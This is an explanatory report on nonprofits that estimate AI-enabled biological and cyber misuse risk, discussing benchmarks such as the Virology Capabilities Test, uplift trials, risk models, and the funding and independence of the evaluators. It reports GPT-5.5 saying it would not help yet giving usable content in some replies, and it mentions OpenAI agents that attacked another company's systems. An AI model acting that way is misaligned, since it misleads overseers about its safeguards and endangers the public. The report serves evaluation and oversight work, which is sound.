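# Nonprofits That Model AI Misuse Risk: Funding, Expertise and Independence

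## What these groups produce and what independence means

AI models that can debug software or explain a laboratory procedure can also help someone who wants to do harm. A small number of nonprofits outside the AI companies try to estimate how much this help adds to the danger of biological and cyber attacks, and how fast that danger is changing. They include SecureBio, the Forecasting Research Institute, SaferAI, RAND and Epoch AI.

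Their figures matter because frontier developers otherwise assess the risk of their own products. These developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that they set up and fund, describes a two-stage procedure in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then the safeguards around it. Outside assessors may help confirm the results "in appropriate contexts". Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, writing that the companies "grade their own homework" and largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns.

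One argument for self-assessment is that developers know their systems best. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists the information and skill that evaluation requires among the main obstacles for anyone else. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, adds that pressure to open up to outsiders may make internal reviews less rigorous. The agency still concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, because people may be more lenient when evaluating their own organisation. A developer that finds a dangerous capability has to pay for safeguards or hold back a product, which gives it an incentive to be lenient. An outside assessment doesn't remove that incentive, but it gives everyone else a second result to compare with the developer's, and someone has to explain any difference.

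### Three kinds of number

Public discussion often treats three different quantities as if they were one.

A capability measurement describes what a model can do. It usually relies on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI models. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, consists of troubleshooting questions about virology experiments. Scores need careful interpretation. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, a programme document from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and that reports do not always give the setting. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

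Uplift is the extra success a person has at a harmful task with AI, compared with the same person without it. Nobody can be in both conditions at once, so researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI and compare the results. The group without AI normally keeps its ordinary tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage over publicly available documents, search engines and software. Others define uplift differently, so claims about it can seem to conflict when they are about different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a RAND paper applies the word to any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves it for harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has rarely used the term, and when it has, it meant the improvement of one model version over another,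 which involves no human participants.

A risk estimate is a probability of harm over some period, often with a measure of the harm's size, such as expected deaths per year. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by SaferAI staff, divides risk modeling into two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to them. A misuse risk model applies both parts to deliberate attacks, giving an explicit, numerical account of how AI changes the chance of an attack or the harm it does. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as "input parameters to a risk model, not the output".

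### From a test score to a probability of harm

Inferring uplift from a benchmark score assumes that people can get the knowledge out of the model, recognise its mistakes and carry out its advice by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers had picked these models for their strong biology benchmark results, and the models ran without safety classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests).

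Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong sequences for molecular cloning. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Only nine participants in total finished the job, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. In a pooled analysis devised after the fact, the team estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for later ones. But it shows that a model can beat experts on a written test without making a novice much more likely to finish the job.

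Some benchmarks are probably better evidence of uplift than others. NTI observes that higher scores on knowledge tests may mean little if an attacker still lacks materials, laboratory capacity or hands-on skill, whereas showing that a system can troubleshoot failed experiments may be stronger evidence. That favours tests like the VCT, whose maker, SecureBio, gives technical input to NTI's working group.

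Getting from uplift to risk takes a different set of assumptions, most of them about people and institutions. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through one case at GovAI, a research nonprofit outside the five. The scenario is a lone attacker, or a very small group, who engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six quantities:

- how many people there are of a given type, such as science graduates;
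- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory;
- what share the authorities would catch or stop;
- what share would try in a given year;
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic;
- how many people would then die.

In one scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps attackers draw up workable plans. Righetti estimates that without added safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

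A trial can inform the second quantity on the list but not the fourth. Righetti estimates the fourth at roughly 0.03 per million a year for science graduates before any AI help, based on case studies, comparisons with other crimes and judgement. The 90% range around the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the central estimate without the AI help is also 0.15%.

Righetti's ten-point rise is an assumption. Hong and colleagues saw no rise in completion of their core sequence, but the upper end of their confidence interval is a 2.62-fold increase, which would take a base of 6.6% to about 17%. Their trial, which used different participants and a different virus, therefore does not quite exclude a ten-point gain.

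When modellers lack data, they use expert elicitation, which means asking selected people for probabilities in a structured way and combining the answers. Righetti had six subject experts and five superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) review the report and give their own numbers. Their median went from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, close to Righetti's. This agreement is some evidence for the estimates, but it would be stronger if the reviewers had not read the report first. Righetti notes that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions.

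### Which group makes which product

The five organisations work at different points along this chain.

- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, mainly makes capability measurements in biology.
- The Forecasting Research Institute mainly makes risk estimates, which it obtains by expert elicitation from specialists and superforecasters. It also helped to run Righetti's survey.
- SaferAI mainly makes risk estimates, including nine models of cyber attacks.
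- RAND, a large US policy research organisation, works on more than one product, but its best-known contribution here is an uplift measurement: a study of whether AI helps people to plan a biological attack.
- Epoch AI mainly makes capability measurements, collecting benchmark results and tracking how they change over time.

SecureBio and Epoch AI mostly supply inputs to risk models. Readers who treat a VCT score or an Epoch trend line as an estimate of danger are filling in the missing steps without noticing. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, of the safety research group Redwood Research, similarly distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. He doubts that one organisation should do both, since they require different skills. He classes SaferAI's ratings of how well developers manage risk as evidence analysis.

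The difference affects how errors can be found. Another laboratory with access to the same model and questions can rerun a benchmark and catch a wrong score. Nobody can check an annual probability of 0.15% against events within a working lifetime, so readers of a risk estimate have to rely much more on the people who made it, and anything that might have influenced those people matters more.

### Four kinds of independence

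*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. It adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests, and to continue their work over time. For organisations that depend on grants and contracts, it helps to split independence into four parts.

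| Kind of independence | Test |
|---|---|
| Financial | Who pays, and can they stop paying? |
| Personal | Where did the staff come from, and where may they go next? |
| Access | Who decides what the group may examine? |
| Editorial | Who can change or delay the text? |

The most familiar worry about independence is money. Many assessors are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that this leaves them open to direct dependence on the companies they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues cite the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings of their own securities, and a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could try another. Foundation grants avoid that conflict of interest. Adan and colleagues class philanthropic grants as resources that the evaluator controls for the funded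 period, and credits from a technology provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. This seems to overstate how much control a grant gives. A foundation may be unable to withdraw a grant halfway through, but it can decline to renew it, and a group that will need to reapply knows this while it is writing.

Personal ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence, though less visibly. Evaluators may soften findings if they have grown close to a developer's staff. They may also do so if they hope to work there later, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Many experts on frontier AI also hold equity in the developers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). But few people have the relevant skills, and Charnock and colleagues think banning everyone with a past connection would be impractical and undesirable. A group that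 employs a developer's former staff warrants closer scrutiny, but those staff are quite often the reason it understands what it is evaluating.

Evaluators can lack the access they need even when they have good relations with a developer. In the summer of 2026, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days inside OpenAI investigating how its AI agents had come to attack another company's systems, but they could not query the model involved. An evaluator who will need the developer's permission again also has a reason to avoid offending it. Buck says Redwood mostly avoids this problem because it could survive losing its official relationships with developers. A group that works only from published material is even freer from this pressure, but it cannot see anything developers choose to withhold.

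Charnock and colleagues would let the developer read a report before publication and remove narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether any cuts matter to the conclusions. The power to delay publication is also a form of editorial control, since a warning about a model is much less useful once the model is on sale. A government client or a foundation could hold these powers too.

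A group can be independent of AI developers in one way but not in another. It may take no money from them but still depend on them for early access to models, or it may take their money under a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds.

### Independence and neutrality

All four tests concern whether someone else can pressure the evaluator, not whether the evaluator or its funder started with a preferred answer. Kalkar and colleagues treat neutrality as a separate requirement. They accept that evaluators may hold views about AI, as long as those views do not determine in advance which evidence counts or how to interpret it. They consider financial conflicts manageable through disclosure and recusal, and ideological conflicts harder to identify and contain.

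The point applies to philanthropy as much as to industry. Coefficient Giving, which funds several of the five groups and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. A funder with that concern has no product to protect and may want accurate figures, if only because false alarms waste its money. But it may also find high estimates more persuasive than low ones, and that preference can affect the results without anyone falsifying anything. It can influence the choice of scenario, the selection of the panel, the value a modeller picks for a quantity nobody has measured, or the decision about which project gets a second grant.

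Kalkar and colleagues go further and argue that a focus on catastrophe already reflects an agenda that developers set, at the expense of more common harms. If they are right, a group could take no money from developers and still share the developers' view of which risks are worth estimating. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the question, since they work for evaluation bodies that could gain from the broader remit they recommend. And a skewed choice of subject does not make a particular estimate wrong. Righetti published the bioterrorism model as a web calculator, so readers who find its assumptions too pessimistic can replace them and see how much the result changes.

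## SecureBio: tests that developers use and pay for

SecureBio is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that tries to prevent catastrophic pandemics. Its Detection division looks for new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. Its AI group measures AI models' knowledge and abilities in the areas of biology most open to misuse.

According to Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, the organization set up its AI team with little money because frontier developers wanted help in working out what their models could do in biology. His account accompanies *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, in which Seth Donoughe, the AI group's outgoing director, explains why he is leaving for RAND. SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*, a record of a January 2024 conversation with advisers to large donors, reports that six months of AI work cost $700,000 and that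 SecureBio could pay for it from core funds only until March or April. Developers helped build the early tests, which differed slightly from company to company.

SecureBio's first customers were therefore the companies whose statements its results might contradict. This doesn't necessarily make the tests worse, because a developer that wants to know whether its model is dangerous needs an accurate answer. But if the results are made public, a bad one can delay a product or embarrass the company, which gives the developer a reason to prefer a favorable one.

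### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The VCT has 322 questions, some with images, according to SecureBio's 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model. The questions cover laboratory methods used in ordinary research that could also help an attacker, but exclude overtly hazardous material. Many test tacit knowledge, which scientists learn in the lab and seldom write down. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions.

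Each question has several possible answers, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones, with no partial credit. This strict scoring helps explain the low median expert score, which OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 gives as 22.1%. SecureBio often gives each expert only some of the questions, so the human results come from many partial attempts.

Disagreement among experts may be another reason for the low scores. Donoughe writes that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree with one another, even on topics they consider settled. A virologist who disagrees with the people who wrote a question is marked wrong, even if the virologist is right about the biology. Review by other experts should remove the most disputed questions, but a test with a median score of 22% probably still contains some.

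The comparison is also with people working alone, whereas people in real laboratories have colleagues. Coefficient Giving's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant to SecureBio in March 2025 to measure how groups of experts do on the VCT.

The number of questions varies between documents. OpenAI reports using 350 virology questions from SecureBio. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of another model, puts the full benchmark at 279 questions, of which 172 need images, and reports results only for the text-only questions. Experts scored 21.1% on those. Scores in different companies' documents may not be comparable unless both used the same version.

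Developers helped to pay for the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* traces the support to the AI Safety Fund, a pool of just over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as contributors, along with philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. Pooling the money makes it harder for any one company to punish a grantee. At first, an outside body, the Meridian Institute, also separated the companies from the grantees. It announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum has run the fund directly since then.

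The VCT has become the standard reference in its field. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *SecureBio AI*, their review of the previous year, that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's tests in documents about their models or in their risk policies. Members of a US House committee discussed the VCT at a hearing, and the Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panels how the risk of a pandemic would change if models did well on it. But Mueller and Donoughe consider it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk, and have made it a focus of their work for 2026.

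### Tests for models that beat the experts

Comparison with experts no longer separates one leading model from another on the VCT, although the models still get some questions wrong. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored them all. Donoughe's deeper concern is that experts write the answer keys, so nobody will be able to write a reliable key for a harder test once models know more than the experts do.

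World Class Biology is SecureBio's attempt to raise the limit, with 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold. Graders check the free-text answers against a list of points that must or must not appear. Mueller reports that experts score under 15%. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of 68% for OpenAI's next flagship model, which was released to selected organisations in June 2026.

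SecureBio puts that result about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5's, which implies that the older model scored about 59%, well above its 53.2% from April. A different version of the model or different settings could explain the gap between GPT-5.5's two scores. A difference of several points between two developers' models may therefore be weak evidence of which one is more capable.

ABC-Bench tests whether a model can carry out work in addition to answering questions. The model acts as an agent, using software tools over many steps, on three tasks that combine biology with programming, such as writing code for a laboratory robot. Biologists with PhDs averaged 24%, and leading models matched or beat them. SecureBio also ran one AI-written protocol on a real robot, which assembled the intended DNA. That is better evidence than a written answer because it shows whether the instructions work.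 Donoughe wants more tests of this sort, in which a model predicts the result of an original experiment and running the experiment shows whether the prediction was right.

None of these tests measures uplift. In Hong and colleagues' trial, high-scoring models did not clearly help novices finish their tasks. ABC-Bench comes closer to the physical work than the VCT does, but having a robot run a correct protocol does not test whether a person could obtain the materials, notice a mistake and try again.

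### Where the money comes from

The AI group has at least five kinds of income: philanthropic grants, money from the Frontier Model Forum, licences, paid assessments and government contracts. Grants from Coefficient Giving are the easiest to trace because it publishes them.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, November 2024 | $4,000,000 over three years | General support |
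| Coefficient Giving, February 2025 | $3,430,000 | Detection's sequencing programme |
| Coefficient Giving | $1,420,937 over three years | Research on risks from biotechnology |
| Coefficient Giving | $570,000 | An early-warning project for pathogens |
| Coefficient Giving, March 2025 | $37,000 | Groups of experts on the VCT |
| Coefficient Giving | $18,550 | A public dashboard of AI biology scores |

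These six grants total about $9.5 million. Only the last two, worth $55,550 together, are specifically for AI work, although the AI group can presumably draw on the general support. Mueller and Donoughe also mention a multi-year Coefficient Giving grant that they secured in 2025, but don't give its size.

SecureBio's revenue rose from $3.4 million in 2022 to $4.3 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024, according to Grantable, a company that compiles US tax filings. Expenses in 2024 were $4.3 million. Grantable's *Securebio Inc* lists eight grantmakers that gave a total of $4.6 million in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Coefficient Giving makes many of its grants, gave the most, at $1.9 million. The Aphorism Foundation gave $1.2 million and Founders Pledge gave $0.9 million.

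Those grants account for about 40% of revenue over the two years. The rest could include individual gifts, developer fees and government money, but the compiled figures don't separate them. So outsiders can't tell from the filings what share of SecureBio's income came from AI companies, the most important figure for judging its financial independence.

It is clearer what developers buy from SecureBio than how much they pay. Mueller and Donoughe write that several frontier developers now license its tests, and they welcome this as a more durable source of income. Developers also commission work directly, including expert comparisons, checks on the quality of tests and pre-release assessments. SecureBio also has a research contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a share in a European Commission contract. Some employees of Anthropic, whose models SecureBio evaluates,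 have donated money as well.

Licensing creates a different pressure from grants. A foundation decides every few years whether to renew a grant, whereas a company that licenses a test can switch to a rival product. SecureBio's strong position with the VCT offers some protection, since a developer that dropped the test while its competitors still reported it would face questions. SecureBio can also keep a test off the market, as it has done with ABLE, which tests whether agents can use specialised biology software. It reserves ABLE for independent assessments, which means giving up licence income but leaves developers less chance to tune their models to the test.

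SecureBio's advice to developers creates a conflict of interest separate from its funding. It has supplied several developers with datasets and lists of dangerous topics, which they use to filter what their models learn. It also built BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts meant to guide developers on what a model should refuse, and uses it to score how well models refuse. When SecureBio assesses a model whose safeguards follow its advice, it is partly assessing its own work. This is hard to avoid because the people who know enough to give the advice are often the same people who know enough to test it. A second evaluator with different prompts would make the results more convincing.

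### The GPT-5.5 assessment

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and switched off the outer filter that blocks dangerous biological requests. OpenAI also covered the costs. SecureBio ran its benchmarks, and three of its biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the models by hand.

The later version outscored every human expert on all the question-based tests, except for one person who answered only two questions on World Class Biology. Its results on agent tasks were strong but harder to interpret, because it refused many of the tasks.

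The most worrying finding about those refusals was that the model sometimes said it would not help and then gave part of the answer or other usable information. On several tasks, its accuracy was higher than the share of attempts it had agreed to make. SecureBio's biologists also saw this behavior in conversation with the model. Counting refusals would therefore have overstated how well the safeguard worked.

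The outer filter was off, so the results reflect only the model's own trained caution. A member of the public would have faced an additional barrier. SecureBio also did not test systematically for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. It concluded that the model's potential to help expert attackers with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

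OpenAI published its own account of the assessment. Much of it matches SecureBio's, often in nearly the same words. OpenAI acknowledges the high scores, the lack of jailbreak testing and the critical conclusion about expert attackers. It leaves out that some refusals still gave useful content and that changes of wording could weaken a refusal. SecureBio describes the model's tendency to steer users towards safer answers as consistent with GPT-5.4, the previous leading model, but OpenAI writes that the new model had "stronger guardrails". Someone who read only OpenAI's version would think the safeguards had improved and would not learn of their most surprising weakness.

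The shared wording suggests that both texts go back to a common draft, which may be the source of the claim about stronger guardrails. SecureBio's own opening summary also leaves out the finding that some refusals contained answers. It calls the refusals "relatively robust" and says that rewording could weaken them, while the evidence for the finding comes later, in the detailed sections. Attributing the omission to OpenAI hiding bad news would therefore be too simple.

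### The $17.2 million grant

While SecureBio's AI group was testing GPT-5.5, its Detection division was awaiting a decision on a grant from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation later awarded the division $17.2 million, the largest grant in this account. SecureBio plans to use the money to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a result from fourteen days to three, sequence more material and extend its nasal swab programme to three more cities. The grant is more than twice SecureBio's total revenue for 2024 and nearly twice the combined value of the six Coefficient Giving grants.

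The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit and legally separate from the company that sells ChatGPT. But its endowment is a stake of about a quarter in that company, so a damaging report on an OpenAI model could affect the value of the foundation's assets. The two boards are also almost identical. The grant grew out of conversations that began in May 2025 with Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. He introduced SecureBio to Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, and both men later moved to the foundation.

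Jeff Kaufman, who has led SecureBio's early-warning work, publicly discussed the conflict when the grant was announced. He asked whether the AI group might hold back criticism of OpenAI so that Detection could get more money later. He thinks the organisation has reasonable defences, citing mainly the GPT-5.5 report. In April the application was at what he considers its most sensitive stage, with months of encouraging signals but no decision. The AI group's leaders knew about the application and published their concerns anyway. Kaufman states the finding on refusals more strongly than the report does, saying the safeguards were illusory on the benchmarks in question.

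He also points out that evaluation fees are a tighter financial link between the two organisations than the grant. When SecureBio evaluates a company's models, the company typically pays, and the money goes to the same group that writes the report. With the grant, the people who receive the money are at least separate from those who judge the models. Kaufman has the same worry about gifts from Anthropic employees.

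Kaufman's main worry about independence is a gradual drift towards leniency that nobody asks for. An evaluator who likes a company's staff and hopes for another contract might give it the benefit of the doubt a little more often each year, without ever deciding to. Kaufman has asked readers to speak up if SecureBio's work seems unfairly kind to OpenAI or Anthropic, or unfairly harsh because the team is overcorrecting. He has also promised to go public, and if necessary resign, if anyone uses Detection's funding to pressure the AI group.

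Kaufman also worries that if outside defences improve, developers may feel able to take more risk with their models. He expects this effect to be small next to companies' legal, moral and reputational reasons for maintaining safeguards, and thinks earlier warning of an outbreak justifies the risk. His largest concern with the grant is that OpenAI will point to it as proof that it is doing its part, and so escape pressure to take more demanding steps. He thinks people should keep pressing the company and should push for regulation, since no developer gains by slowing down alone. This seems right, but it relies on the public to give OpenAI little credit for a grant that SecureBio has good reason to praise.

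### The rules that are meant to prevent bias

SecureBio has protections that separate Detection from the AI group, which has its own leadership, budget and deliverables. The OpenAI Foundation's grant can pay only for Detection and places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish. According to Kaufman, Shavit asked to review SecureBio's policies before the award to make sure they were strong enough.

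This separation is incomplete. Mueller runs the whole organisation, and Donoughe credits him with a part in every technical and strategic decision the AI group has made over the past two years. The divisions also work together, and in 2025 they built an AI tool that helps Detection sort suspicious genetic sequences. The separation stops a budget holder in one division from spending the other's grant, but the executive director can still know that a harsh report might cost the organisation more than a year's income.

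The other protections govern assessments. SecureBio sets them out in a statement of principles that builds on AEF-1, a shared standard for AI evaluators, and also links to a separate conflict of interest policy. The main commitments are these:

- SecureBio discloses in every public report whether it received funding for the work, along with other relevant conflicts.
- It never accepts payment that depends on the results.
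- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its reports.
- Developers see reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but cannot remove unfavourable findings.
- If it cuts anything, it says whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions.
- It keeps holdout sets, test tasks that it shares with nobody outside.

SecureBio keeps its holdout sets private because a company that has seen the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and get a score that overstates what its model can do. The company could also tune the model to refuse those particular questions, which would make the model look safer than it is. SecureBio compares results on the private tasks with results on the shared ones, and a large gap would be a warning sign. OpenAI calls its 350 virology questions "fully held-out", but it appears to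 run them itself, so they would not count as a holdout set in SecureBio's stricter sense.

SecureBio's payment rule bars fees that depend on an assessment's result, but no rule can require a developer to return after a result it disliked. Letting developers see reports before publication carries a smaller risk. SecureBio has the final say over the text, but the developer can argue about emphasis while the report is a draft, and the published principles set no limit on how long that may take.

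The commitment to publish a separate report does more practical good than either. SecureBio says it publishes alongside the company so that nobody takes its findings out of context. In the GPT-5.5 case, without SecureBio's own text, the public would have had only OpenAI's summary and no way to notice what was missing. The commitment applies to results that SecureBio considers suitable for disclosure. It has good reasons to withhold some biological details, but readers have to trust its judgement about which ones.

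### How much the April report proves

The GPT-5.5 report rules out the crudest suspicion, that SecureBio would withhold any criticism of OpenAI to protect its funding. Its AI group published a weakness that OpenAI's account omitted, while OpenAI was paying for the assessment and a foundation tied to OpenAI was considering a grant worth more than twice SecureBio's 2024 revenue. The foundation then made the grant, which gives Detection's staff one case against any fear that criticism would cost them the money.

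Kaufman's fear of gradual drift is much harder to settle with a single report. Nobody knows what the same team would have written with no money at stake. The report might have been identical, or it might have put the finding about refusals in the opening summary. Placing the finding further down could reflect mild leniency, or an ordinary judgement that the model refused dangerous requests well on the whole. The team also knew about the conflict, and people tend to take more care over a decision when they expect scrutiny, so leniency is more likely in later routine assessments than in this closely watched one.

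The incentives will probably grow. SecureBio writes that a detection system able to protect a whole country would need far more money than this grant provides, so it will be looking for funders again. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising, and lists independent institutions for evaluating models among the field's needs. If the foundation starts to fund evaluators, the AI group could apply for a grant itself, and the separation between divisions would no longer help.

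SecureBio's next assessment of an OpenAI model gives some further reassurance about the group's independence. Its public summary prominently reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts on BioTIER, while the best models refuse over 90%. It would be difficult for SecureBio to be lenient with this score, because every developer's model faces the same prompts and a low score stands out. Phrases like "relatively robust" leave much more room for leniency. Someone checking whether SecureBio has begun to favor paying developers could start by seeing whether it uses such phrases as freely for developers that don't pay it.

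## The Forecasting Research Institute: probabilities from panels

SecureBio can show that a model outscores virologists, but its test scores don't measure the chance of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tries to estimate that chance by asking panels of people. Its president is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments led to the idea of superforecasters. One of its panels put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT.

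FRI can do this work without a developer's permission, as long as experts will answer a long questionnaire and other organisations run the tests and trials that the questions are about. This avoids SecureBio's problems with access and fees, but FRI depends on a small field of biosecurity researchers and on one foundation for money.

### Money from one foundation

Coefficient Giving supported Tetlock's planning work in October 2021 and has paid for much of FRI's work since. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists two grants from December 2022, worth $6,305,675 over three years. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists two more from February 2025, worth $10,080,000, also over three years. In 2024 Coefficient Giving added $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts who forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects.

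The smaller awards are for narrower projects. Coefficient Giving gave $358,850 for work on "tripwire" evaluations, tests whose results are supposed to trigger action. It gave another $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. FRI also received $100,000 for a benchmark of how well language models forecast, $60,000 to analyse data from forecasting competitions, and a $75,000 prize from Coefficient Giving for its report on a 2022 tournament about existential risk. Together with the larger awards, these total about $18.2 million, nearly twice the total of SecureBio's six grants from the same funder.

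Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of FRI's budget. Spread evenly, the 2022 grants come to $2.1 million a year, about two-thirds of the $3.1 million in revenue Grantable reports for 2024. Adding half of the AI panel grant brings the share to roughly 85%. These figures are rough because charities often book a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it. The 2025 grants come to $3.4 million a year, more than FRI's total revenue in 2024.

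No AI developer appears in these grant records. Developers may still have paid FRI, since US charities can keep donors' names out of the public copies of their tax filings. But FRI could continue without any money developers may have given, while it could hardly continue without Coefficient Giving's funding.

The 2025 grants are partly for estimating existential risks and finding early warning signs of them, which gives FRI a reason to keep studying catastrophes. Its incentive to report high risk estimates is less obvious, and it has published a survey in which forecasters lowered their estimates after seeing new evidence.

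### How the panel reached 1.5%

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They recruited the experts from the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, biosecurity think tanks and attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% of the experts had a doctorate. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

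People who go to workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than the average biologist does, and this could raise the estimates. The superforecasters came from outside the field and gave similar answers, which suggests that recruitment doesn't explain the result. However, experts' earlier writing may have influenced the superforecasters.

Participants first estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary memo, they then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which AI achieved a given result in the first quarter of 2026. The experts' median rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in the scenario where a model matched the top team of virologists on the VCT. It rose by about as much for some other capabilities.

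A respondent who imagines a model passing the VCT by early 2026 also has to imagine that AI is improving quickly and that the models of 2028 will be better still. The 1.5% includes the effects of everything else the respondent expects in that scenario, so it doesn't imply that passing the VCT would by itself make an epidemic five times as likely.

The two medians also make sense together only if respondents thought the scenario unlikely. For one consistent forecaster, the overall risk is a weighted average, where *p* is the probability that a model reaches the threshold:

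overall risk = *p* × (risk if it does) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if it doesn't)

If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk with such a model is 1.5%, *p* can be at most 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Group medians don't have to fit this formula exactly, but the panel's timelines are consistent with it. The median respondent didn't expect AI to match the top team until after 2030.

The experts' median for a scenario in which AI enables half of all non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus is harder to explain. It was 1.25%, slightly less than for the VCT, yet this scenario seems far more dangerous than one in which a model has done well on a test. The likelier explanation seems to be that people struggle to scale very small probabilities and settle on "several times higher" for anything alarming, though the VCT scenario might also include help for trained biologists, who could do more with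 it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later panel estimated the risk of a different danger, an AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and its estimates also rose fivefold between slow and rapid AI progress.

With safeguards, the forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the added risk. In its headline findings, FRI describes these safeguards as measures against jailbreaks and a legal duty on companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Further down the memo, it adds that frontier models would also have to be proprietary, with closed weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This condition is demanding, because a developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights. A ban on publishing them would also benefit companies that sell only closed models.

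### From a percentage to deaths

Multiplying each probability by the 100,000-death threshold gives the minimum expected deaths, which are 300 a year at 0.3% and 1,500 a year at 1.5%. For the influenza scenario, the minimum is 1,250 a year without safeguards and 400 with them.

The true expectation could be much higher, because an epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, 14,000 expected deaths a year at a probability of 1.0% imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At that severity, FRI's 1.5% probability would mean about 21,000 expected deaths a year.

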